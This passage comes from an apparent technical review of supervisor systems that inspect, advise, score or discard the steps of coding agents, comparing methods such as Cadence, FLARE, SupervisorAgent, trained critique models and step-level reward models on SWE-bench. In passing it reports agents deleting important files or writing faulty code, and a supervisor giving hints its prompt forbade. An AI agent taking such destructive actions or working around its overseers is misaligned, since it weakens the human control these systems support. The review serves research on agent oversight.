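To check whether chance could explain these leads, Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores tasks where two methods had the same outcome and measures whether one method did better on more of the remaining tasks than coin flips would predict. They also corrected for making many comparisons at once. Cadence's lead was significant against every alternative except LivePlan in Moatless, where the corrected p-value was 0.1175. That lead could well be due to chance, so it is not clear that Cadence beats LivePlan when the agent's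 tools suit LivePlan's rules.

In mini-swe-agent, Cadence reduced token use per task from 1.42 million without a supervisor to 1.03 million, partly because the average run shortened from 53 steps to 46. In Moatless, where runs were already short, Cadence added about five steps and increased token use by about 50%. These figures count GPT-5.2 tokens the same as tokens from the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they understate how much supervision adds to the cost.

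Gemini 2.5 Flash also has a lot of room for improvement as an agent. With GPT-5-mini as the agent, Cadence's gain in mini-swe-agent fell from 25 points to less than 5.

### What the schedule adds and what the discards add

Cadence differs from the five-step supervisor in two ways, since it varies the interval and can discard a step. Wang and colleagues also tested versions of Cadence with only one of these features. Together with the main results, they give a comparison for mini-swe-agent in which each feature is either present or absent:

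| Schedule | Advice only | Advice or discard |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 steps | 34.00% resolved, 10.1 inspections, 1.75 million tokens | 42.00% resolved, 8.0 inspections, 1.20 million tokens |
| Cadence's schedule | 35.00% resolved, 6.8 inspections, 1.11 million tokens | 42.33% resolved, 5.9 inspections, 1.03 million tokens |

Letting the supervisor discard a step added 7 to 8 points under either schedule. Varying the interval added at most one point, but it cut inspections by about 30% and tokens by 15% to 36%. The comparison is imperfect because the plain five-step supervisor probably used a simpler prompt than Cadence's. However, discarding steps also helped at fixed intervals of 3 and 7, adding 12 and 7 points respectively.

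The agent resolved the most tasks, 45.67%, when it was inspected at a fixed interval of 3 steps with both verdicts available. That was ten more tasks than with full Cadence, but it took 12.5 inspections per task, more than twice as many, and 15% more tokens. The difference in resolved tasks was not significant (p = 0.24), so the extra inspections may not have helped. The main benefit of Cadence's schedule is a similar result with fewer inspections and tokens.

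Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that well-timed inspections are more useful than evenly spaced ones. They base it on the version with a fixed interval of 7. With both verdicts available, that version used as many tokens as Cadence and nearly as many inspections (5.1 against 5.9), but resolved only 33.33% of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues' tests of other settings weaken this argument. With a growth step of 4 instead of 2, Cadence made 5.5 inspections per task and resolved 37.00% of tasks. A growth step of 6 gave 4.4 inspections and 34.00%, and a base interval of 7 gave 4.6 inspections and 36.00%. All three did better than the fixed interval of 7, but only by 1 to 4 points, compared with 9 for the standard setting. The standard setting was the best of five tested on the same 300 tasks used for the main result, so some of its lead may be luck. A designer who copies the schedule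 for another agent should probably expect the smaller advantage.

The second set of tests kept the schedule and removed one of the two interventions. When Cadence treated every verdict as advice, the resolve rate fell from 42.33% to 35.00%. When it discarded every step it inspected, the rate fell only to 38.00%, which is surprisingly good given that it threw away good steps along with bad ones. After a discarded step, the agent has to make one more proposal, and it can repeat the same action if it was sound. An action that should not have run can create much more work. Wang and colleagues mention agents that deleted important files or introduced faulty code, then needed further steps for repairs.

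The same pattern appears in individual runs. Two experts picked out 112 successful runs that would probably have failed without the supervisor, and in 88 of them the decisive intervention was a discard.

### Synchronous and background inspection

Cadence's inspections are synchronous, meaning the agent waits for each verdict. If the supervisor takes L seconds to answer and inspects the run m times, the agent waits m × L seconds in total. At 20 seconds per answer, Cadence's average of 5.9 inspections would add about two minutes to a task. Wang and colleagues measured the tokens Cadence uses but not the time it takes, so the actual delay is unknown.

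The alternative is to inspect in the background while the agent keeps working. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor at Meta that works this way because programmers were waiting for the agent's answers. It starts an inspection every few steps. After each of the agent's actions, the scaffold checks whether an inspection has finished and, if so, adds any guidance to the prompt. In a live trial, the agent's time per session did not change significantly.

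However, the advice arrives late. If the supervisor takes L seconds to answer and the agent takes s seconds per step, guidance about a step arrives roughly L/s steps later. With a 20-second answer and 5-second steps, the agent would be four steps further on, and might have built on the mistake or already corrected it. Nanda and colleagues observed the agent recovering by itself before the guidance arrived, which made the guidance redundant.

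A background supervisor also cannot undo the step it has judged, because the step has already run; it can at most stop later steps. *PAUSE* (2026) describes one such system, SICA, whose background overseer can notify the agent of a problem or stop the agent altogether.

No experiment with Cadence directly compares synchronous and background supervision. Wang and colleagues modelled their fixed-interval supervisors on Wink but made them synchronous, so that delays would not affect the comparison of intervals. Their results on discards still offer indirect evidence. If being able to discard a step adds 7 or 8 points for an agent like Gemini 2.5 Flash, then using a background supervisor means losing those points in exchange for speed.

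FLARE's design falls between the two. While the agent works out its next step, a small supervising model diagnoses the step just completed and rates it safe, trivial or critical. If the rating is critical, the agent has to propose the next step again, with the diagnosis in its prompt. Because both run at the same time, the agent should have to wait only when the supervisor is slower.

The mistaken step has already run by then. This matters little for a faulty edit, which the agent can edit again, but a lot for a deleted file. On tasks that had failed without supervision, one run with *FLARE* succeeded 14.10% of the time, compared with 7.80% for a second attempt without it. The paper lists extra computation and possible delay among its limitations but does not measure either.

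A supervisor can also be small enough to inspect every step before it runs. Zhao and colleagues trained one such model, HiSentinel, with 1.7 billion parameters. Unlike Cadence, it can let an action pass without comment, and it did so for most actions, stepping in about five times per task. When it steps in, it either sends the action back with advice or pauses the run to ask a person for missing information.

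On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a run with HiSentinel took 763 seconds on average, including the agent's own work. Zhao and colleagues tried to shorten this by reusing computation from one inspection to the next. The supervisor processed 22% fewer tokens, but the average time fell by only 6 seconds, which suggests that the supervisor's reading took up a small part of the total. Reusing computation also changed a few verdicts, and the agent resolved 18 of the tasks instead of 22, so Zhao and colleagues dropped the method.

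### Letting events trigger the inspection

A supervisor can inspect when a particular event occurs instead of after a set number of steps. *PAUSE* uses a single event, the agent's first edit to the source code. The supervisor steps in once at that point to guide the repair plan, whether or not anything looks wrong. In the Devstral run on Django issue 10973, this would have been step 6. This approach avoids repeated inspections and reaches the agent before it has turned a wrong idea into code, but it leaves everything after the first edit unchecked, including whether the agent carries out the plan.

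SupervisorAgent, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, built for teams of cooperating agents, instead filters the steps with a short program. Like LivePlan's rules, the filter needs no language model. It calls the supervising model in four main situations:

- The step ended in an explicit error.
- The agent's last few tool calls were identical.
- A set number of steps has passed, between 4 and 8 depending on the benchmark.
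- The result of the step is longer than 3,000 characters.

The third condition is again a fixed interval, so the filter adds to periodic inspection without replacing it. SupervisorAgent inspects a step only after it has run, so it cannot prevent an action, but it can change what the agent reads next. The supervising model may approve the step, add a hint, or replace the result with a corrected or shortened version. After an error, it may also pass a question to a separate agent for checking. A limit of two hints per subtask keeps it from sending endless hints to an agent that does not respond.

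Lin and colleagues mainly tested the system on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that often require searching the web. The agents answered 50.91% correctly with or without the supervisor, and used 29.68% fewer tokens with it. Only two of the six benchmarks involve writing code:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success without and with SupervisorAgent | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions | 92.07%, 92.68% | −23.74% |
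| MBPP | About 1,000 beginners' Python problems | 85.68%, 84.43% | −6.62% |

The gain on HumanEval is one problem. Neither benchmark involves searching a large project or preserving existing behaviour, so these results give little idea of how the filter would work for a coding agent that fixes bugs in a repository.

On GAIA, Lin and colleagues found that supervision cut token use by 29.68% but raised the average time per task from 234 to 321 seconds. Nearly all of the delay, and about half of the saving, came from having a model shorten long results. With the shortening switched off, tasks took 236 seconds on average and the token saving was 15.96%.

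Rewriting can also lose information. Lin and colleagues found that agents relied on details that looked like clutter, such as the structure of a web page or a mark showing that text had been cut off, and did worse when the supervisor removed too much. Coding agents would probably run into this often. A hundred-line Python file can easily exceed 3,000 characters, so opening one could trigger the filter, and the shortened version might leave out the line with the bug.

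## Training small models to give written feedback

LivePlan and Cadence use large commercial models as supervisors. Small models cost far less to run, but without training they tend to give poor advice. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to supervise six coding agents. Five of the agents are open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the sixth is OpenAI's o3-mini. The agents stay unchanged. Every 5 or 10 steps, the supervisor reads the run and adds written feedback to the agent's prompt, but it cannot stop a step.

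### The parts of a critique

The supervisor reads the issue, the run so far and its own earlier feedback. If that is too long for the model, the middle of the run drops out. The supervisor then fills in a fixed form, which begins with 12 kinds of error:

| Group | Errors |
|---|---|
| Specification | Violating the task's requirements; acting outside the assigned role; repeating steps; failing to notice that the task is finished |
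| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the problem; choosing the wrong tool; inventing facts or results; missing or misreading information |
| Coordination | Drifting off the task; pursuing a goal that doesn't serve it; forgetting earlier findings; checking the work poorly |

For each error it detects, the supervisor gives one sentence of evidence and one sentence on how to recover. It then rates the run as on track, in need of correction, or in need of critical intervention, and ends with a sentence or two of overall guidance.

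The prompt instructs the supervisor to keep its guidance high-level, with no code, commands or hints about where in the code to look, on the grounds that "the agent understands the codebase better than you". It also instructs the supervisor to assume that the run is on track unless there is clear evidence of a problem.

The last part of the form covers the step budget. An agent may take up to 150 steps and loses any work it has not submitted by then. After step 100, the supervisor's prompt also includes the number of steps used and an instruction to recommend submission if the agent has a plausible fix or is stuck.

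### Imitating a stronger teacher

In the first stage of training, the small model learns to reproduce the critiques of a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6. Gandhi and colleagues had two agents, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, work through 500 training tasks while Opus wrote a critique every five steps. CWM-32B's runs produced 4,532 examples, and Qwen3-Next's produced a similar number. Gandhi and colleagues discarded malformed critiques but kept well-formed ones from runs that later failed, because they thought success depended more on the agent than on the supervisor.

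The training objective is to maximise

E₍z,f\*₎ [ log P_θ(f\* | z) ]

Here z is everything the supervisor reads at one inspection, f\* is the critique Opus wrote at that point, and θ stands for the small model's parameters. P_θ(f\* | z) is the probability that the small model writes exactly f\* after reading z, and E is the average over all the training examples. Training adjusts θ to make the small model more likely to write Opus's critiques.

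The imitation worked better for naming errors than for giving advice. A separate judge model rated 132 critiques and found that 67% of Opus's pointed in the right direction and were specific enough to act on, compared with 29% of the small model's. Of the small model's critiques, 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps.

### Learning from the best and worst of ten

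The second stage deals with this gap. At each inspection, the small model writes ten critiques, and Opus picks the best and the worst based on whether their guidance is correct and clear. Correct guidance addresses any serious error and moves the task forward. Gandhi and colleagues keep a pair only if the best critique meets both standards and the worst fails at least one.

They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the better text more likely relative to the worse one. The objective is to maximise

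E₍z,f_c,f_r₎ [ log σ( β log (π_θ(f_c | z) / π_ref(f_c | z)) − β log (π_θ(f_r | z) / π_ref(f_r | z)) ) ]

The chosen critique is f_c and the rejected one is f_r. The model in training assigns a critique the probability π_θ, and a frozen copy from the end of the first stage assigns it π_ref. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a critique has become since then. The function σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given change affects the objective.

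Suppose training has made the chosen critique twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln ½), or about 0.14, and σ of this is 0.53. At the start of the second stage, both fractions equal 1, so the value is 0.50.

Neither objective includes the result of the run. The small model learns to write what Opus would write or prefer, and only the final tests can measure whether this helps an agent fix bugs.

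### Results for six agents

Gandhi and colleagues tested the supervisors on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the mini-swe-agent scaffold. Because of limited computing power, they gave only the 4B model the second stage of training. They used Opus as a supervisor with two of the agents.

| Agent | No supervisor | 4B, untrained | 4B, imitation | 4B, both stages | 8B, imitation | Opus 4.6 |
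|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 11.4% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 24.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.6% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 31.4% | – |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 29.4% | – |

The best trained supervisor improved each of the six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and all the gains were statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the training. The untrained 4B model added less than 2 points for three of the agents and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.6.

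The paper reports the better result from two feedback intervals, 5 or 10 steps, for every configuration. This gives each supervisor two chances to do well, while the unsupervised agent gets one. The choice of interval probably contributed little to the main gains, though. The best trained supervisor for every agent is listed with an interval of 5 in the significance tests, so fixing the interval at 5 beforehand would have produced the same numbers.

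Much of the 8B supervisor's 16-point gain seems to come from getting the agent to submit a patch at all. Without a supervisor, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in only 36.0% of its runs, and about 60% of those patches were correct. With the 8B supervisor, it submitted one in 83.4% of runs, and about 45% were correct. The untrained 4B supervisor achieved half of that gain, so the reminder about the step budget may explain much of the improvement, but Gandhi and colleagues did not test the reminder separately.

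The results for GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini are better evidence of useful advice. Without a supervisor, both already submitted a patch in more than 95% of runs, so their gains of 14.4 and 10.4 points with one must come almost entirely from better patches. GPT-OSS-120B also edited at least one of the right files in 75.8% of tasks, up from 57.4%.

The training tasks came from the same projects as SWE-bench, although none of them was a test task. The supervisors could have learned facts about Django or SymPy that helped in the tests. A check on 300 tasks in other programming languages gives some idea of how far the skill carries over. The 8B supervisor raised Qwen3-Next from 9.7% to 11.7% and Qwen3-32B from 1.3% to 3.3%. Both gains are 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 and 5.0 points on SWE-bench Verified. Each amounts to six tasks, so luck could explain much of it.

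The trained supervisors were also cheap. Adding the 8B supervisor cut Qwen3-Next's cost per task from $0.08 to $0.03, including the supervisor's own share, because the agent needed fewer steps. The cost fell from $0.07 to $0.03 for GPT-OSS-20B and from $0.05 to about $0.04 for Qwen3-32B. With Opus as the supervisor, Qwen3-Next cost $0.17 per task and Qwen3-32B cost $0.27. Per resolved task, Qwen3-Next cost roughly $0.40 alone, $0.12 with the 8B supervisor and $0.45 with Opus. These figures use market token prices and exclude training costs.

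### What the small model learned

Imitation training taught the small 8B model some very basic things. The share of its critiques that followed the required form rose from 43.4% to 85.8%, and the share containing invented commands fell from 19.3% to zero. Of the 354 errors the untrained model raised, 330 were about poor checking, and it usually advised the agent to run the test script. On one Django task the agent had no such script, and after this advice it stopped correcting its own work and submitted a corrupted file.

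The trained supervisor did better in a similar situation. On Django issue 9296, the agent was adding a method with sed, a command-line editing tool, and each attempt inserted more copies of the method into the file. The supervisor identified the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and told the agent to rewrite the file another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later.

An 8B supervisor trained by imitation did not learn what to do when an agent ignores it. In a test that Gandhi and colleagues describe, with CWM-32B as the agent, the supervisor raised the share of runs stuck in a loop from 13.6% to 31.0%. The agent submitted a patch on 350 of the 500 tasks, down from 433 without supervision. It had resolved 126 of the 150 tasks it now left unfinished when it worked unsupervised. The supervisor most often caused failures by repeating the same demand at every inspection. On Django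 issue 13012, it gave feedback 13 times, much of it nearly identical, and the agent stopped acting on it.

The imitation objective helps explain this because it compares each critique with the one Opus would have written at the same point, regardless of what the agent does next. A sensible critique can therefore score well even when it has already been repeated many times.

### Guiding the agent or solving the task

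As the paper's title indicates, the supervisor is meant to steer the agent without solving the task. To see whether this restriction matters, Gandhi and colleagues also gave Opus an older prompt that allows detailed advice, including code. With that prompt, Qwen3-32B resolved 40.6% of the tasks instead of 26.8%, and Qwen3-Next resolved 48.0% instead of 38.2%. The cost per task rose to $0.34 and $0.24, respectively.

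They then compared the agents' final patches with Opus's advice on a subset of 50 tasks, one of which is missing from the results for the longer interval:

| Advice from Opus | Interval | Average share of patch lines copied | Patches with over 30% copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5 steps | 32% | 23 of 50 |
| High-level | 5 steps | 1% | 1 of 50 |
| Detailed | 10 steps | 27% | 10 of 49 |
| High-level | 10 steps | 0% | 0 of 49 |

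Gandhi and colleagues call this "backseat driving". In Django issue 12193, a form widget modified a set of attributes that it should have copied first. Opus, the supervisor, wrote out the faulty method and a corrected version, and the agent transcribed the correction. Every line of the final patch came from Opus, and the patch passed the tests.

An agent that copies will also copy mistakes. For an issue in the documentation tool Sphinx, Opus suggested either changing some existing classes or adding a new one. The agent chose the new class and wrote 46 lines around it, 70% of them copied. The developers' fix has no such class, and the agent's patch failed. Liu and colleagues saw the same weakness in agents that followed SAGE's detailed plans. One plan included an edit to a file that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for the file for ten steps and finished without a patch, though it had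 resolved the same task without help.

The agent resolved 32 of the 50 tasks with detailed advice and 22 with high-level advice. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the difference to copying. They are probably right, but their measure could overstate how much the agent copies. Many bugs have one obvious fix, so two competent programmers may write the same line independently. High-level advice contains almost no code, so it can't be used to measure how often this happens. A better baseline would be the overlap between Opus's code and the patches the agent writes without supervision.

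Even so, the result weakens the case for treating a higher resolve rate as evidence that feedback improved the agent's own work. When the agent copies the supervisor's fix, the resolve rate partly measures how well the supervisor can program. The usual comparison, with the same agent unsupervised, can't separate the agent's improvement from the supervisor's contribution. That may not matter to someone who only needs the bug fixed, but the relevant comparison for them is with Opus doing the task itself, and the paper doesn't make it.

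This may affect studies of other supervisors that use strong models. LivePlan's advisor recommends only the next step, but Liu and colleagues did not measure copying. In one of their examples from Ansible, the advisor named all five key elements of the developers' fix before the agent had edited anything. The agent followed some of the advice, but later reversed one of the edits and failed. If it had succeeded, its success would have been due largely to the advisor.

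AI helpers in general seem prone to giving away the answer. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), they revealed the full solution in 14.2% of cases under standard conditions, compared with 5.4% for human helpers. The help also did not consistently improve performance on new problems.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics for tasks that have no automatic test. A critique earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the model being criticised follows it, and the revision improves that particular aspect. These conditions link the improvement to the advice, but a critique that dictates the correction would still be rewarded.

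It is harder to argue that Gandhi and colleagues' small supervisors solve the task for the agent, because they rarely had a complete fix to give away. But their feedback is not always high-level. On a SymPy issue, the trained supervisor told an agent blocked by a missing package to read the source code directly, then named a file and line as the source of the problem. The supervisor's prompt forbids such hints, and counting copied lines would not detect them.

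The evidence that small models should learn high-level advice is thin. When Gandhi and colleagues trained an 8B supervisor on Opus's detailed critiques instead of high-level ones, Qwen3-32B resolved 12.6% of the tasks rather than 13.8%, and Qwen3-Next resolved 24.6% rather than 25.2%. These are differences of six and three tasks, respectively. The detailed supervisor may also have had less training data, since the runs by CWM-32B yielded 3,135 usable detailed critiques and 4,532 high-level ones.

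Removing the supervisor tests more directly whether feedback improves an agent's own work. In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on runs it had produced under the supervision of a larger model. Working alone on projects it had not trained on, it then resolved 38.9% of the tasks, up from 28.7%. Training on the larger model's own runs gave almost the same result, 39.5%, but cut the agent's score on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%. The agent trained on supervised runs scored 25.8% on that benchmark.

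### Whether the supervisor must be stronger

Liu and colleagues did not test their view that an advisor must be stronger than the agent to help, since every advisor in their study was stronger. Their stock messages are a small counterexample because they helped a little without an advisor. An agent may well be able to recognize that it is repeating itself without making progress, yet fail to do so.

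The trained 4B supervisor helped agents many times its size, which looks like a larger counterexample, though size is only a rough guide to ability. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. More importantly, the supervisor learned from Opus, which is far stronger than any of the six agents. Liu and colleagues could reply that the help still came from a stronger model, through training rather than live advice. The untrained 4B model's poor results also fit their view.

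A cleaner test needs a supervisor that had no stronger teacher. One way to train it is to reward advice for what happens afterwards. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for short programs, rewarding a critic according to how well a fixed model corrected its code. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, extended the idea to agents in the middle of a run. Their method, Caddie, stops a run at a random step and has the supervisor write 16 critiques. The agent continues from each one to the end, and critique i receives the reward

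Rᵢ = (1/N) × (R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N))

where R(τ) is the final score of one continued run and N is the number of continuations per critique, normally one. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely. This removes a blind spot in Gandhi and colleagues' objectives, because advice that an agent ignores or misuses earns nothing.

Polezhaev and colleagues tested Caddie mainly on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The agent decides for itself when to ask for advice. Both the supervisor and the agent it trained with started as Qwen3-4B, so neither was stronger. The following results are for questions with the passages supplied:

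| Agent | No supervisor | Kimi K3, untrained | Caddie, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.56% | 29.13% | 46.88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 30.19% | 51.00% |

The 4B supervisor helped all three agents, including the far larger Kimi K3. But when Kimi K3 was prompted to supervise the 27B agent, that agent did worse. On this task, a supervisor did not have to be stronger than the agent to help it, and being stronger was not enough to make its advice useful.

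It is unclear how far these results carry over to programming. Kimi K3 scored below the 27B model when working alone, so the tight limit on text length in these tests may have held it back. The gains also shrank to between 1 and 6 points when agents larger than 4B had to search Wikipedia for the passages. Rewarding outcomes also gives the supervisor a reason to solve the task itself. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that, on tasks short enough to solve in one step, the supervisor's best strategy may be to work out the answer and tell the agent to copy it.

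Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the closest test on code in *How to Train Your Advisor*. They trained a small advisor model on issues from a single Python project, rewarding both correct patches and fewer steps, and had it advise the coding agent every five steps. On 49 other issues from the project, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone resolved 61.2% in an average of 19.1 steps. An untrained advisor cut the average to 13.7 steps but lowered the resolve rate to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, the agent resolved 61.2% in an average of 14.4 steps. The same advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3, also without lowering its resolve rate.

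A small advisor can therefore save a much stronger coding agent some work. It did not help either agent resolve more issues, and part of what it learned may apply only to that project. Asawa and colleagues also found no improvement on competition mathematics, where they think their 7B advisor could not offer GPT-4o mini anything new. They conclude that an advisor can help only if it can learn something the agent hasn't already learned.

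That condition is looser than the one Liu and colleagues set. The missing knowledge can come from a stronger teacher, the outcomes of many runs or experience with one project. Mei and colleagues' results suggest that the supervisor may not even need knowledge the agent lacks. Opera improved most of their coding agents with both weak and strong supervisors, and even when an agent's own model supervised it. Opera also tracks each problem until there is evidence that the agent has fixed it, which may partly make up for a weak supervisor.

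A stronger supervisor still brings larger gains when its advice is good. Under the same high-level prompt, Opus raised Qwen3-32B's score by 18.0 points, while the best small supervisor raised it by 5.6. The agent's own ability also limits the gains. On DeepSWE, a set of long engineering tasks, Qwen3.5-9B resolved no tasks, either alone or with GPT-5.6-Sol advising it.

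## Supervisors that work from numerical scores

An agent can ignore or misapply written advice. A supervisor can instead give each action a number, which the scaffold uses to choose what the agent does next. Some developers use these scores only in training, to decide which of the agent's habits to reinforce, and the finished agent works without a supervisor. Training can use information that is unavailable during a real task, such as the hidden tests or the project developers' own fix.

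### What a step score estimates

*AgentPRM* (2025) defines the score of an action as the expected future success after the agent takes it. For a task that ends in a pass or a fail, this is a probability:

Q(h, a) = P(the final code passes, given the run so far h and the next action a)

The definition assumes that the same agent carries on as usual afterwards. Averaging Q over all the actions the agent might take gives V(h), its chance of success before it chooses. The difference is the action's advantage:

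A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

If the agent has a 40% chance of success and opening a file raises it to 55%, that step's advantage is 0.15. A search that turns up nothing might have an advantage near zero, so nobody has to decide whether it was an error.

The correct score also depends on the agent. A large rewrite may be a good choice for a strong model but a bad one for a weak model, so a scorer trained on one agent's runs can be inaccurate on another's.

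### Labels from the end result

End-of-task tests give one label per run, but training a scorer requires one for every step. Math-Shepherd labels each step by continuing from it several times and counting the successes, and *FunPRM* (2026) describes the same method for code generation. Labeling one 50-step run of a coding agent with eight continuations per step would take 400 extra partial runs. If the true chance of success from a step were 75%, the estimate from eight continuations would still typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

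Each continuation also has to start from the same state of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) argues that Docker containers, a common kind of sandbox, can't be reliably returned to an earlier state. Saving and restoring a container can break its background processes. Replaying the earlier commands in a new container is slow and can lead to a different state, because process timing and outside systems vary.

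They used a cheaper kind of label. They collected 80,000 runs, marked each 1 or 0 by its final result, and trained a model called a critic to estimate Q from them. In the simplest version of this method, every step inherits the label of its run, and training minimises the squared error:

loss = ½ (predicted score − label)²

Many of these labels are unfair, since a good step in a failed run gets a 0. Averaging over many runs partly corrects this. If three of ten similar steps came from successful runs, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.3, which is the estimated chance of success. This works only if the training data contains enough similar steps.

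A predictor of the final result can also drift as a run gets longer. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) applied one such predictor to 500 runs at every tenth step. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final results being predicted were the same. A supervisor can use such scores to rank runs at the same step, but if it intervened whenever a score was below a fixed threshold, it would interrupt too often early on and too rarely later.

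### Searching a tree of runs

One of the earlier systems to steer a coding agent by scores was SWE-Search. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, built it on the Moatless scaffold and stored the versions of the code in a tree, so that the agent could return to an earlier version and try something else. The system repeats four steps:

1. A formula selects a state of the project to continue from.
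2. The agent proposes an action there, and the scaffold executes it.
3. A prompted language model reads the run up to that point and returns a value with a written explanation.
4. The system adds the new state and its value to the tree.

The formula for selecting a state is

priority = V(s, a) + C√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + αe^(−β(d−1)) − κ√d

V(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. N(s) and N(s, a) count the visits to the state and to the action, so the second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. The state's depth in the tree is d, and C, α, β and κ are constants. The last two terms encourage branching near the start of a run and discourage going ever deeper.

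The agent receives the written explanation when it tries again from an earlier state. On SymPy issue 15678, the agent stopped too soon, after its tests passed. The value model identified untested cases and gave a low value. With that feedback, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then corrected its patch.

On SWE-bench Lite, the search raised the resolve rates of five models by 4.0 to 6.7 percentage points. GPT-4o went from 25.7% to 31.0%. Antoniades and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 23%, but they seem to have divided each gain by the higher score. Dividing by the baseline score, as is usual, gives an average of about 30%. However, the comparison favors the search, which could run for up to 100 iterations per task, while the baseline agent had no comparable budget for second attempts.

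The value model also misjudged the early phases of work, giving low values to searches that had found the right file, until Antoniades and colleagues wrote separate prompts for searching, planning and editing. When the search produced several finished solutions and at least one was correct, selecting by value yielded a correct one 73% of the time.

### Choosing among candidate actions

SWE-Shepherd uses a simpler method. It scores several candidate actions at each step and executes only the best, so the sandbox doesn't have to be copied. Zainullina and colleagues tested this method with their critic on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Averaged over repeated runs, the resolve rate rose from 22.8% to 32.4% for a fine-tuned Qwen model and from 22.0% to 29.2% for GPT-4o.

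The gain depends on how well the scorer chooses. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that the method does no harm if the chosen actions have an average advantage of at least zero across the situations the supervised agent encounters. Suppose the agent proposes four actions with success chances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. A random choice gives 0.4 on average and a perfect scorer gives 0.6. A scorer that prefers the plausible but wrong action gives 0.2, which is worse than using no scorer.

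SWE-Shepherd may be a case of this. Dihan did not label steps by the final result but gave them points for signs of progress, such as running without errors, opening a relevant file, editing the right file and avoiding repetition. Each label also includes the points of later steps, reduced by a discount factor γ:

label = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a search worth 0 followed by steps worth 0.5 and 1 would get a label of 0 + 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26. Dihan then scaled the labels to lie between 0 and 1. The scorer is a language model that takes the issue, the recent steps and a candidate action as input, with an added layer that outputs one number. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the label.

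On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5-mini as the agent, the scorer made runs shorter but did not help the agent resolve more issues:

| Agent | Resolve rate | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-swe-agent alone | 57% | 15.2 | $0.029 |
| With SWE-Shepherd | 51% | 12.2 | $0.053 |

A difference of six tasks in 100 could be luck. More worryingly, the scores hardly separated success from failure. Steps in resolved tasks averaged 0.489 and steps in unresolved tasks averaged 0.482. The labels probably explain this, because an agent can open the right file, edit it and still write the wrong fix. The faulty patch for Django issue 11179, which put new code on the wrong deletion path, might well have scored highly.

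Dihan also lists SWE-Search at 31% and $0.274 per task, more than nine times the cost of mini-swe-agent alone. The two systems use different scaffolds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tree search, but it suggests that an elaborate search can be hard to justify when a simple agent performs well.

Bhandari and colleagues had a strong general model choose from the list of candidates, instead of using a trained scorer. On Terminal-Bench, this raised success by 5% to 10% with four or eight candidates, but made almost no difference with two. The choosing models were much stronger than the agents, solving 82% and 88% of the tasks by themselves, while the agents solved about 47% and 73%. However, a model that can only choose among the agent's proposals cannot dictate a fix the way Opus did in its detailed written advice. Bhandari and colleagues regard the method as closer to a thought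 experiment than a practical tool, because it requires extra computation at every step.

### Scoring against a rubric

SWE-TRACE scores work against a list of criteria written for the particular issue. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, trained one model to write these rubrics and another to apply them. A rubric may name the files that matter, the kind of edit to expect, a sensible order of work and a reasonable number of steps. The score adds up how well the run meets each criterion, qₖ, multiplied by the criterion's weight, wₖ:

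s = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_Kq_K

If three criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a run that fully meets the first, half meets the second and misses the third scores 0.65.

The scorer was trained on pairs of complete runs on the same issue. In some pairs only one run passed the tests, and in others a judge model rated one run's way of working higher. Training minimises −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ is the score of the better run, s⁻ is the score of the worse one, and σ is the logistic function. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores rank runs but are not probabilities of success.

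Han and colleagues use the scorer in two ways. While training the agent, they score each run as a whole after it has finished, and combine the score with the test result:

reward for a failed run = (1 − m) × s

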